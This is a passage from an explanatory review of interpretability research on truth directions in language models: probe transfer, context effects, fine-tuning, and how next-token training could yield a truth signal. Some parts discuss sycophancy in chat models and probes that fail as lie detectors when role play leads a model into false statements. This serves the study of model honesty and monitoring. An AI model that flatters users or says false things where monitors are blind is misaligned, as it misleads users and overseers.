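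To look for specific directions, the researchers trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations and repeated this several times. The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the set. After they removed the shared directions, new probes could still separate true from false statements of the kind they were trained on, but mostly did little better than chance on other kinds. In a separate experiment, the researchers erased the information that predicted one kind of truth. Probes retrained on a second kind still worked on that second kind and transferred to some of the others, but no longer to all of them. This suggests that some directions serve several kinds of truth without serving every kind. The "spectrum" in the paper's title is this range from general directions to specific ones.

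The degree of transfer also depended on how closely two probes' directions matched, once Ying and colleagues measured the match in a suitable way. For probe directions w_A and w_B, they computed

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how their entries vary together. Take w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8, so they look nearly opposed. But if the first entry of the activations has a variance of 100 and the second only 0.01, and the two vary independently, the weighted similarity is 0.998. The entry on which the probes disagree hardly varies, so it hardly affects their scores.

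This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. If one probe sorts those statements almost perfectly, another whose scores correlate with it must sort them well too. Still, the result shows that two probe directions can look unrelated and pick out the same difference.

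Fine-tuning for chat seems to change this geometry. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic replies in the base versions of both a 70-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the chat versions, the AUC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. Two Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the researchers put a stronger penalty on large probe weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though they did not test whether it causes the behaviour. The base models matter more for the question of what text alone can teach. Transfer from factual statements to sycophantic replies was better before chat training, so chat training did not create what those statements and replies have in common.

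The directions had only small effects on the model's output. Ying and colleagues added them to the computations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured log P(correct) − log P(incorrect), where the incorrect answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. Specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the odds of the correct answer over the incorrect one were 3 to 1, these changes would make them about 3.15 to 1 and 2.8 to 1. Marks and Tegmark's intervention, by contrast, turned a confident TRUE into a confident FALSE. The sizes of the interventions aren't directly comparable, but the difference in tasks might also help explain the results. A model might rely on a truth direction when it labels statements but make little use of it when it chooses an answer.

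### How the preceding text changes a probe's output

Most of the statements so far have stood alone, but in ordinary text other sentences come before them. A reader should become more confident of a statement after reading another sentence only if that sentence is more likely when the statement is true than when it is false. A description of children playing in water supports the claim that they are wet. Random letters are equally likely whether or not the children are wet, so they should not change the reader's confidence.

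Denials are more complicated because their effect depends on what the reader already knows. If someone says the description of the children is wrong, a reader who cannot see the picture loses their reason to think the children are wet. But if someone denies that New York is in the northern hemisphere, a reader who knows better can ignore the denial and still work out that New York has its shortest days in December.

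Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested both situations in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024). They used school science questions and descriptions of pictures that the model could not see, and labelled the preceding sentences "correct" or "incorrect". The table gives the average probability of truth from a difference-of-means probe on Llama-2-7B. The probe was trained on statements with nothing relevant before them.

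| Preceding sentences | Science questions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting, called correct | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Supporting, called incorrect | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Contradicting, called correct | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Contradicting, called incorrect | 0.46 | 0.39 |

Calling the sentences incorrect made a large difference for science and none for pictures. A sensible reader would do nearly the reverse, since they might already know the science but would have no other information about the picture. The probe may not be at fault, because the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" after a supporting picture description also barely changed when the prompt called the description incorrect (0.57 and 0.58).

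Irrelevant text also moved the probe's output. For science questions, random characters shifted it 68% as much as relevant sentences did on average, and unrelated sentences shifted it 79% as much. For pictures, the figures were 99% and 110%. Training the probe on statements preceded by relevant sentences reduced these errors, but they remained large.

Schouten and colleagues then intervened on Llama-2-13B to test whether the direction plays a part in inference. When they moved the activations of supporting sentences towards "false", the probe's probability that the following statement was true fell by up to about ten percentage points. The same intervention on contradicting sentences raised it. So the way the model processes one sentence's truth partly determines where a related sentence falls along the same direction. This is better evidence that the model uses the direction than a probe's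 accuracy is, although the experiment measured the effect with a probe and not by the model's answers.

Whole conversations can have a larger effect. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B using basic questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, each paired with both possible answers. When they told the model in the prompt that it was "opposite day" and included a few reversed answers, the direction favoured wrong answers. It might have been tracking the answer the model would give. To prevent this, they refitted the direction with opposite-day examples included, so that it had to mark the factual answer in both situations.

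Even the improved direction reversed during role play. Lampinen and colleagues replayed a scripted conversation in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The direction still favoured factual answers to basic science questions, but it favoured false answers to questions about the conversation's subject. The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras but was still 95% on basic science. A conversation about machine consciousness had a similar effect, though it is weaker evidence because people dispute the right answers. A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun changed very little.

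Such a conversation is no reason to believe in chakras, but someone predicting what the speaker will say next should take it into account. Lampinen and colleagues so attribute the reversal to the role the model was playing, not to a change in its knowledge. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. This is a serious problem for anyone using a probe as a lie detector, because the signal reverses on exactly the subject where the model has started to say false things.

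### Directions that fine-tuning creates

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two variants of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the activations of the two variants with AUCs of at least 0.9997. When Zolfaghari reworded the questions by swapping words, changing the sentence structure or translating them into another language and back, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

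These figures are weak evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text, because the fine-tuning produced most of the difference that the probe detected. The probe also had to tell two models apart, rather than tell true statements from false ones within a single model. Zolfaghari showed how easy it is to tell models apart by fine-tuning pairs of them on random data unrelated to honesty. Probes distinguished those pairs with AUCs of about 0.99 to 1.00. The figures from before fine-tuning, between 0.72 and 0.84, are better evidence about pretraining, because there was only one model then and the difference must have come from the answers.

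The fall on reworded questions is also odd because the same probes transferred almost perfectly to exam questions on other subjects in four of the five models. If they depended on exact wording, they should have failed there too. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, so the models in the rewording test may have had different fine-tuning settings, and the probes could have failed because those settings left different traces in the models. Rewording need not destroy a direction learned in pretraining. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, reports that a change of register (style of language) left the truth direction largely intact, while negation and a change of text collection did not.

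### Why positive and negative results can both be right

Many of the conflicting results come from probing different layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. On negated statements, their AUC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, but they transferred well in the middle layers. Whether a researcher concluded that the model has a general truth direction would therefore depend on whether they probed layer 7 or a middle layer.

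The same experiment helps explain earlier findings. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues described accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for only about 10%. At layer 12, which they had studied, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as a stage in the model's processing. Bao and colleagues also read Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, so some of the failures they found on negation might disappear a few layers later.

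Datasets matter just as much. In the same model, a probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" transferred to statements about cities, with an average AUC of 0.96. However, probes trained on statements about cities failed on statements that required counting, such as the claim that exactly two cities on a list of five were in Germany. Even a probe trained on similar statements about two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. Some information about the right answer was therefore present, but the probe trained on shorter lists did not detect it. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from finding the truth signal and how much from the counting itself.

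Asking the model a question also changes the result. When Poulis and colleagues asked whether each statement was correct, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the ones they had found without the question. Yet probes for one-step sums, trained and tested with the question included, transferred perfectly to facts. The question may lead the model to evaluate different kinds of statement in a similar way, which would make the general direction partly a product of the prompt.

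The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as success, so the same result can support an optimistic paper or a sceptical one. An AUC of 0.6 shows that a direction carries some information about truth on a new kind of statement, which refutes the claim that nothing transfers. But it is far too low for a lie detector, which would need to work on unfamiliar lies at a fixed cut-off.

The newest models in these experiments, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, came out in 2025. It is hard to predict how newer models would do, because the evidence on scale is mixed. Bao and colleagues found that transfer across negation improved as models became more capable. But Lampinen and colleagues found that the role-play conversations changed the factuality direction most in the largest Gemma 3 model they tested and very little in the smallest.

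## What agreement and contradiction between sentences reveal

Models trained only to predict text already separate true statements from false ones, so ordinary text must contain something that distinguishes them. It isn't obvious what, because nobody labels the false sentences. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, trace a similar worry about grammar to a 1967 proof that a learner shown only grammatical sentences cannot in general be sure of finding the right grammar. The problem is less severe if the learner estimates how probable each sentence is instead of classifying it as allowed or forbidden. For learning truth, the useful probabilities are how likely statements are to occur together.

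### Sorting statements by who asserts them together

People rarely contradict themselves within a few sentences. A learner with no prior information about whales could find that many documents contain the claim "whales are mammals", some contain "whales are fish", and hardly any contain both. It could then infer that the two claims are probably incompatible.

The rarity of two statements appearing in the same document is evidence that they conflict only if they appear together less often than chance would predict. If one document in a thousand contains a certain statement about whales and one in a thousand contains a certain statement about tin prices, chance would put both in about one document in a million. Finding no document with both in a collection of 10,000 is therefore no evidence that they conflict.

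Two statements can also be rare together because one makes the other redundant. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) give the example of someone who says "I have two cats". That person is unlikely to continue with "I don't have a cat", which is a contradiction, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing, but could continue with "One is orange". More text from the same person would help distinguish contradiction from redundancy, since an owner of two cats may well write "I have a cat" somewhere else.

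Incompatibility alone shows the learner that at most one answer to a question is true, but not which answers to different questions go together. With three questions and two possible answers to each, it leaves 2³ = 8 ways to pick one answer per question. To connect the questions, the learner needs agreement, where documents that give a certain answer to one question also tend to give certain answers to the others.

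Suppose eight documents each answer the same three multiple-choice questions. The right answer to every question is A, but the learner doesn't know this. The table shows two versions of the collection.

| Document | Scattered errors | Coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | AAA | AAA |
| 5 | BCD | BBB |
| 6 | CDB | BBB |
| 7 | DBC | BBB |
| 8 | BDC | BBB |

With scattered errors, the four AAA documents form six pairs, and each pair agrees on all three questions, for 18 agreements out of a possible 18. The other four documents also form six pairs but agree only 3 times out of 18. The learner can therefore distinguish the AAA group and, without any labels, form a "false" category of every answer incompatible with those the group shares. This category includes B, C and D, even though they also contradict one another.

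With coherent errors, both groups agree 18 times out of 18, and neither stands out.

### Why the labels can be swapped

In the collection with coherent errors, swapping every A and B turns the four AAA documents into BBB and the four BBB documents into AAA, so the collection as a whole is unchanged.

No rule that looks only at which answers occur together can decide whether to call AAA or BBB true. If it picks AAA before the exchange, it has to pick BBB afterwards, because BBB now occupies the same place in the pattern. But the exchange leaves the collection unchanged, so the rule also has to pick AAA. More documents of the same kind would not help. Agreement reduces the eight possible ways of labelling the answers to two, but no further. The sign ambiguity of the unlabelled probe that Burns and colleagues built is the same problem inside a model's activations.

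Burns and colleagues could fix their sign with a conjunction of two incompatible claims, which has to be false. That doesn't work here because neither group of documents contains the conjunction "The answer is A and the answer is B." Each group is consistent, so logic can't rule out either one.

### What can break the tie

The simplest tie-breaker is frequency. Suppose that five documents say AAA and three say BBB, and that each author independently has a probability p of getting everything right and otherwise gets everything wrong. If both answers seemed equally plausible beforehand, the odds in favour of AAA are

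(p / (1 − p))^(5 − 3)

With p = 0.6, the odds that the majority is right are 2.25 to 1. With p = 0.4, they are about 0.44 to 1, so the majority is probably wrong. Counting therefore assumes that people who write about a subject are right about it more often than not, and that they reached their answers separately, because fifty copies of one press release are no better evidence than the original. When the groups are equal in size, the exponent is zero and frequency doesn't help, whatever p is.

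A learner can also identify the truth when only a minority of documents state it, if the errors in the rest are scattered. Suppose authors who don't know the answers to three questions choose at random among the three wrong options for each. The probability that four of them all write the same three answers is (1/27)³, or about 1 in 20,000. If 4 documents in a collection of 20 give the answers AAA and the other 16 all differ from one another, AAA is more likely to be right than any of the others. This assumes that the facts lead people who are right to the same answers and that people who are wrong make independent mistakes. The assumption is often false, because a mistake in a popular textbook, a religious doctrine or an advertising campaign can give thousands of people the same wrong answer.

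Text on other topics may help as well. If the dispute is over whether the moon causes the tides, the learner also has tide tables, fishing guides and sailors' diaries, most of them written by people who took no part in it. The times of high water in these texts follow the moon, which fits one side better than the other, so the two groups no longer have matching patterns. This assumes that those texts describe their own subjects correctly and that the mistaken side hasn't produced its own tide tables. Support from other topics is probably why Slocum and colleagues had trouble implanting a false law of gravity. But a large false system, such as astrology, can also have textbooks, tables and case histories that support one another.

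Explicit markers, such as "it is a myth that" or a fact-checker's verdict, look like the labels that the training text otherwise lacks. A learner can work out from text alone how people use them, because an author who writes "it is a myth that whales are fish" usually goes on to say that whales are mammals. This shows which statements an author rejects, but not which are false. If the AAA documents call B a myth and the BBB documents call A a myth, swapping the labels changes nothing. If only the AAA documents do this, the two sides differ, but choosing the AAA side assumes that people who debunk claims are right more often than the people they debunk. That is reasonable for professional fact-checkers, who compare claims with records, but much less reasonable for conspiracy websites, which also promise to expose lies.

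### Reading entailment from probabilities

Contradiction shows which statements cannot be true together. Entailment, where the truth of one statement guarantees the truth of another, gives the learner more information. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proved that, under certain assumptions about speakers, the probabilities of sentence pairs reveal which sentences entail which.

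Their simplest speakers are truthful and otherwise talk at random. Suppose a speaker is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two. At each step they can say "I have at least two cats" (x), say "I have at least one cat" (y) or stop, which the proof writes as $, and they choose with equal probability among the options that are true. Only a speaker with two cats can say x, and that speaker always has all three options open. So the probability of saying x and then y is

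p(xy) = 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27

and the probability of saying x and then stopping, p(x$), is also 1/27. The two are equal because y is true whenever x is. In the other direction, p(yx) is again 1/27, but p(y$) is 1/3 × (1/4 + 1/9), or about 0.12, because a speaker with one cat can say y and stop but cannot add x. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(x$).

Real people don't talk at random, and they tend not to tell listeners what they already know. The main theorem therefore uses what linguists call Gricean speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should convey as much relevant information as possible without saying too much. Having said x, a Gricean speaker adds y with a probability proportional to

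exp(α·I(y | x) − c(y))

Here I(y | x) is the information that y gives a listener who has already heard x, c(y) is the effort of saying y, which is greater for long sentences, and α is how much the speaker cares about being informative.

If x entails y, then y tells the listener nothing new, so I = 0 and only the cost of y remains. Stopping conveys nothing either. The probability of adding y, divided by the probability of stopping, therefore depends only on their costs. The same is true of a speaker who says y and then considers repeating it. This gives the test:

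x entails y if and only if p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

In logarithms, the score is

Ê(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

and entailment gives a score of zero. The comparison with repetition is there because a long sentence is unlikely after anything, whether or not it is redundant.

Here is an example with invented probabilities. The first sentence is "I have two cats", and the speaker stops after it with a probability of 0.40. The possible second sentences all take the same effort to say, so p(yy) / p(y$) has the same value, 0.05, for each.

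| Second sentence | Probability after "I have two cats" | Divided by 0.40 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a cat | 0.02 | 0.05 | ln(0.05/0.05) = 0 |
| I have a dog | 0.10 | 0.25 | ln(0.25/0.05) ≈ 1.6 |
| I don't have a cat | 0.0004 | 0.001 | ln(0.001/0.05) ≈ −3.9 |

The scores in the table run from strongly negative for contradictions to positive for new information, so some sentences in between will score zero without being entailed. For example, "I am badly allergic to cats" might have a probability of 0.02 after "I have two cats", because few people with bad allergies keep two. An erratum to the 2022 paper acknowledges this weakness, and Merrill and colleagues restate that a score of zero means either that x entails y or that y nearly contradicts x.

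The theorem assumes that listeners take in every sentence the first time and that the model's probabilities are exactly right. It also assumes that speakers say what they believe, but not that their beliefs are correct, so the writing of sincere astrologers would contain the same entailments as the writing of astronomers.

Exact probabilities are hard to estimate from text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimated how much text a learner would need if it only counted how often each pair of sentences occurred. For sentences of four words, it would need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had. Each further word multiplies the requirement by 21, so sentences of ten words need about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as many. A language model can do better than counting by generalizing from similar sentences. But the test depends on p(yy), the probability of the same sentence appearing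 twice in a row. People almost never write that way, so a model can estimate p(yy) badly and hardly increase its loss.

The test worked in an artificial language with seven possible utterances and three possible states of the world. The researchers simulated Gricean speakers and trained a trigram model, which predicts each utterance from the previous two, on up to ten million texts. Entailed pairs scored much closer to zero than other pairs, and the trigram model separated the two groups better than counting did.

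A more general theorem in the same paper, which drops the Gricean assumptions, shows that text probabilities determine entailment whenever any two different sets of entailments would give some text different probabilities. The proof gives no method for finding the entailments. Conversely, if two sets of entailments produced identical text, no test on the text could distinguish them. Likewise, if the text of the AAA and BBB documents would be the same whichever group were right, it cannot show which group is right.

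### The test on real models

Merrill and colleagues tried the test on twelve models, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. They used four collections of sentence pairs that crowd workers had built and labelled, plus artificial pairs for particular constructions. On the crowd workers' pairs, the score detected entailment better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicted. Entailed sentences scored higher than sentences that added new information, which means that the models assigned higher probability to redundant continuations than to informative ones.

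Contradictions should score lower than entailed sentences in any case, but they don't explain this pattern, which was much the same when the researchers left them out. It also doesn't look like a failing of weak models, because the reversed test generally worked better in models that predicted text better. In one model, Pythia-12b, the test also improved during training, with a sharp rise on three of the collections after about a billion tokens.

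The artificial pairs gave mixed results. The original direction worked for sentences with "and" or "or", and mostly for numbers. The reversed direction worked for quantifiers such as "all" and "some", for passives, and for sentences like "Liam baked Noah a cake". Some of these reversals are weak evidence. "All of the crops failed" is paired with the non-entailed sentence "None of the crops failed", a contradiction, which should also score low under the original theory. "Liam baked Noah a cake" is paired with "Liam baked Noah", to which a model might assign a low probability simply because it is bizarre.

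Merrill and colleagues suspected that people are more redundant than Gricean speakers. To check, they searched books, news, Wikipedia, reviews and online answers for runs of six sentences in which the first five entailed the sixth. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of runs met this condition, depending on the source. By their rough calculation, Gricean speakers would produce such a final sentence at most about once in 22,000. Of the entailed sentences, 44% repeated something and 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one restaurant reviewer complained at length about watery oysters, then ended by saying the oysters were a disappointment.

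Speakers may repeat what matters because listeners miss things. If that were the cause of redundancy, repeating the first sentence several times before applying the test should restore the original direction, because no listener would still have missed it, but the direction stayed reversed. The repetition did make the test more accurate, but padding the text with blank spaces helped nearly as much, so the improvement probably came from the extra computation.

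The explanation that Merrill and colleagues prefer is that a conclusion is easier to process after the reasons for it. They write Δ(x, y) for the amount by which hearing x reduces the cost of y. The score then becomes

Ê(x, y) = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y)

where E(x, y) is the score that Gricean speakers would give. Suppose that Δ(y, y) is 1. An entailed conclusion has E = 0, and if the first sentence makes it much easier to process, with Δ(x, y) = 4, it scores 3. An unrelated sentence with E = 1.6 and Δ(x, y) = 0 scores only 0.6. The order has reversed.

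This account could explain the observed pattern but doesn't yet predict it, because nobody has measured Δ and the theory doesn't specify when Δ will be large. The account has some indirect support, since it implies that adding an irrelevant sentence to the first part should weaken the effect. Adding one, such as "James lives in Tokyo" before the conclusion that Olivia lives in France, did lower the scores in all of the largest models, though not consistently in smaller ones. The account might also explain the exception for "and" and "or", since "I saw James or Olivia" mentions someone who did not appear in "I saw James", so the first sentence does little to prepare for it. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the models might be estimating the probabilities wrongly, in which case the reversal would not be evidence about how people write.

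Whatever its cause, the reversal matters for learning from text. The probabilities carry information about entailment, but the researchers needed people's labels to find out which direction meant "entailed". Knowing how statements relate would not settle the dispute between AAA and BBB either, since both groups are consistent, but it would mean that very little outside evidence is needed. If a tie-breaker establishes that A is the right answer to one question, agreement between the documents lets us label the other two A answers true, and incompatibility lets us label all three B answers false. If the tie-breaker is wrong about that question, all six labels are wrong.

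## How predicting text can produce a truth signal

Training adjusts a model to better predict the next token, so a truth signal should form only if it helps with that prediction. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that it does, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. For example, an author who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to call the Earth flat. A model that represents the moon claim as false can therefore give "flat" a higher probability when the author describes the Earth's shape.

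The hypothesis is close to the persona account, in which models learn to recognize groups of speakers, some more truthful than others. But a model might recognize a group by its style. Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a truth signal could form without stylistic cues by training very small models on artificial data that contained only subjects and answers.

### How much a model gains by detecting falsehood

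Each training example is a sequence of four tokens, x y x′ y′. The subjects x and x′ stand for phrases like "the capital of France", and the answers y and y′ for words like "Paris". Every subject x has one correct answer, g(x). Each example also has a bit T, hidden from the model, which is 1 (true) with probability ρ and 0 (false) otherwise. If T is 1, both answers are correct. If T is 0, each answer is a random pick from the set A of all possible answers, so it is occasionally correct.

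Suppose a model has memorized every correct answer but doesn't use y when it predicts y′. Its best prediction gives the correct answer a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A|, where |A| is the number of possible answers, and each wrong answer a probability of (1 − ρ)/|A|. A model that also had access to T could predict y′ better, by giving the correct answer a probability of 1 when T is 1 and every answer a probability of 1/|A| when T is 0.

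If there are very many possible answers, the gain from knowing T takes a simple form. In a true sequence, the probability of the answer that follows rises from about ρ to 1, which lowers the loss by log(1/ρ). In a false sequence, it rises from (1 − ρ)/|A| to 1/|A|, which lowers the loss by log(1/(1 − ρ)). The average gain is therefore

H₂(ρ) = ρ·log(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ)·log(1/(1 − ρ))

This is the binary entropy of ρ, measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is largest at ρ = 0.5, where knowing T saves one bit. At ρ = 0.99, knowing T saves only about 0.08 bits, and at ρ = 1 it saves nothing because there are no false sequences to detect.

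A case with four possible answers and ρ = 0.5 is small enough to work through. A model that ignores T gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 and each of the three wrong answers 0.125. Its average loss on y′ is

0.625 × log₂(1/0.625) + 3 × 0.125 × log₂(1/0.125) ≈ 0.42 + 1.13 = 1.55 bits

A model with access to T has no loss on true sequences and a loss of log₂ 4 = 2 bits on false ones, so its average loss is 1.00 bits.

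No real model is given T, but a model can infer it by checking whether y matches the answer it has memorized for x. They match with probability 0.625. After a match, the probability that T is 1 is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, because some matches are lucky guesses. The correct second answer then has a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and each wrong one has 0.05, for a loss of about 0.85 bits. After a mismatch, T must be 0 and the loss is 2 bits. The average is

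0.625 × 0.85 + 0.375 × 2 ≈ 1.28 bits

Checking y against memory therefore achieves about half of the possible gain, 0.27 bits out of 0.55. The rest is lost to lucky guesses, which are rare when there are many possible answers. With 512 answers, the number in Ravfogel and colleagues' main experiments, knowing T would save 0.99 bits at ρ = 0.5 and inferring it would save 0.98.

The calculation also predicts that a model must memorize the correct answers before it can develop a truth signal, because until then it has nothing to compare y with.

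### How one layer can compare an answer with memory

To find out how a model might make the comparison, Ravfogel and colleagues studied a model with one attention layer followed by layer normalization. They fixed the attention so that each token draws equally on itself and all earlier tokens, and trained only W, the matrix that determines what each token contributes. Every token has one entry of the activation that marks it as having been read, written e, and another that raises its probability as the next token, written u. After training, W had roughly this structure:

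W·e_x = −α₁·e_x + β₁·u_g(x)

W·e_y = α₂·e_g⁻¹(y) − β₂·u_y

Here g⁻¹(y) is the subject whose correct answer is y, and the four coefficients are positive. A subject such as "the capital of France" adds to the prediction of "Paris" and subtracts its own entry. The answer "Paris" adds the entry for "the capital of France" and subtracts from the prediction of "Paris".

A token that attends to both x and y receives the sum of the two contributions, which the paper calls ζ:

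ζ(x, y) = −α₁·e_x + α₂·e_g⁻¹(y) + β₁·u_g(x) − β₂·u_y

The table shows ζ when all the coefficients are 1 and the subject is the capital of France.

| Entry | Answer "Paris" | Answer "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of France, as read | −1 + 1 = 0 | −1 |
| Capital of Italy, as read | 0 | +1 |
| "Paris", as a prediction | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 |
| "Rome", as a prediction | 0 | −1 |

The true pair cancels completely, so the squared length of ζ is 0. Nothing cancels for the false pair, so the squared length is 4.

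Before normalization, no linear probe can separate true from false, because it measures activations along one direction and the true and false activations differ in length. The activation at this stage is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the answer, so the activations for France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same total as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris. A linear probe's scores for the two true pairs must then add up to the same total as its scores for the two false pairs, so it cannot put both true pairs above a cut-off and both false pairs below it.

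Layer normalization removes this obstacle. Leaving out some position terms that can cancel, the activation at the token y before normalization is e_y + p₂ + ½ζ, where p₂ is an entry that marks the second position in the sequence. The ½ comes from attention averaging over two tokens. The squared length is 1 + 1 = 2 for a true pair and 1 + 1 + ¼ × 4 = 3 for a false one. Dividing by the length turns the position entry, which was 1 in both cases, into 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. A probe that read only this entry and used a cut-off of 0.64 would sort every pair correctly. The published proof omits the factor of ¼ and so overstates the gap, but the conclusion holds either way.

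The same step makes the model more confident about y′ after a true pair than after a false one. Suppose there are 20 subjects with 20 answers, all four coefficients have grown to 3, and we again ignore the position terms. At x′, the entry for the correct second answer is 1 before normalization, whatever came earlier. The squared length of the whole activation is 2 after a true pair and 6 after a false one, so normalization reduces this entry to 0.71 or 0.41, respectively. The model multiplies the normalized entries by about 9.1 (the square root of the number of entries, 83) and converts them to probabilities. The correct answer gets a probability of about 94% after a true pair and 35% after a false one.

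The circuit distributes the other 65% crudely. After "capital of France, Rome, capital of Japan", it still predicts "Paris" because "Rome" did not cancel that prediction, so "Paris" ties with "Tokyo" at 35%. An ideal model would spread its prediction evenly over all 20 answers, since the second answer in a false sequence is random. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, given this structure, the correct answer has a clear lead after a true pair and no lead after a false one.

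They also prove that, in a slightly simpler model, three large training steps are enough to produce the structure. Two steps on predicting y from x store the facts and make each subject subtract its own entry. The subtraction helps because normalization fixes the total length, so shrinking one entry enlarges the others. One step on predicting y′ then produces the contributions of the answer tokens. The proof suggests that these contributions arise because they remove irrelevant memories. When the model predicts the capital of Japan, its memory of the capital of France takes up part of the fixed length. Subtracting the last answer read removes that memory if the answer was "Paris", but leaves it in place if the answer was "Rome".

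On this reading, the cancellation is useful even when all the text is true. The theory predicts the cancellation at ρ = 1, and when Ravfogel and colleagues trained the simplified model only on true sequences, it still separated true pairs from false ones, which were absent from its training data. This complicates the case for the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, because in this model a truth signal can form as a by-product of clearing away old predictions, even when T doesn't help predict the text.

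But this result depends on the attention being fixed. When Ravfogel and colleagues also trained the attention at ρ = 1, the model learned to attend only to x′, which is a simpler way to avoid the clutter. Information about the first pair then no longer reached the place where the model predicts y′, so the truth signal never formed. In a model that learns where to attend, the false sequences may therefore make the earlier statement worth attending to. The researchers can explain why attention moves away from the first pair when every sequence is true, but not why it stays there when a few are false.

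### When the signal appears during training

In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, with 512 subjects, 512 answers and ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the model had memorized the facts, and it gave the correct second answer a probability near 1 whether or not the first answer was correct. Truth encoding appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, the model began to give the correct second answer a lower probability when the first answer was false.

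The delay is understandable because using T would reduce the model's average loss only slightly. At ρ = 0.99, a model that ignores T has a loss of 15.6 bits on a typical false sequence, compared with 9 bits if it had access to T. But only one sequence in a hundred is false. By the time the signal appeared, the model had trained on nearly a million sequences, of which fewer than 10,000 were false.

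This fits what happened when the researchers varied ρ from 0.5 to 1. The signal took longer to form as ρ rose, but it still formed at 0.999, where only one sequence in a thousand is false. It never formed at ρ = 1. The smaller gain at high ρ is a natural explanation for the delay, although no theory predicts the timing.

The fully trained model used much the same mechanism as the simplified one. It learned to represent each subject and its correct answer by roughly opposite lists of numbers, so the average of a true pair was close to zero. Probes could separate true from false only after normalization, and they did well only at x′, where the model has to predict the second answer. In Ravfogel and colleagues' tests with 512 facts, the AUC at x′ was 0.92, 0.96 and 0.91 for models whose activations had 64, 128 and 256 entries. With 4,096 facts, it fell to 0.75, 0.89 and 0.86. With 32 entries,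 it stayed near 0.5, perhaps because such a small model could not store the facts reliably enough to check anything against them.

At y, the AUC was never above 0.62. This is a problem for a theory of what probes find in large models, because researchers usually read the activation at the end of a statement, which corresponds to y. In four out of five runs with a three-layer model, however, the model made the comparison at y in the first layer and then copied the result to x′. Large models have dozens of layers, so a signal at the end of a statement is compatible with the theory.

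Ravfogel and colleagues then moved to English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple statements about facts such as where a person works or which language they speak. They made a false version of each statement by swapping in another answer of the same type, then paired true statements with true ones and false with false. The models were still small, but they had the same kinds of components as ordinary language models. Again they memorized the facts quickly and only later separated true from false. By the end of training, the separation in the final layer was almost perfect. Because the researchers built truth co-occurrence into the data, the experiment shows that this pattern can produce a truth signal in a more realistic model, but not that ordinary text contains the pattern.

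The paper also examines a model trained on ordinary text, Pythia-6.9B, using copies saved at different stages of its training. Each copy was given a series of CounterFact statements in which the statements before the last were either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true, and how much more uncertain the model was, as measured by entropy, after false statements than after true ones.

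| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty after false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
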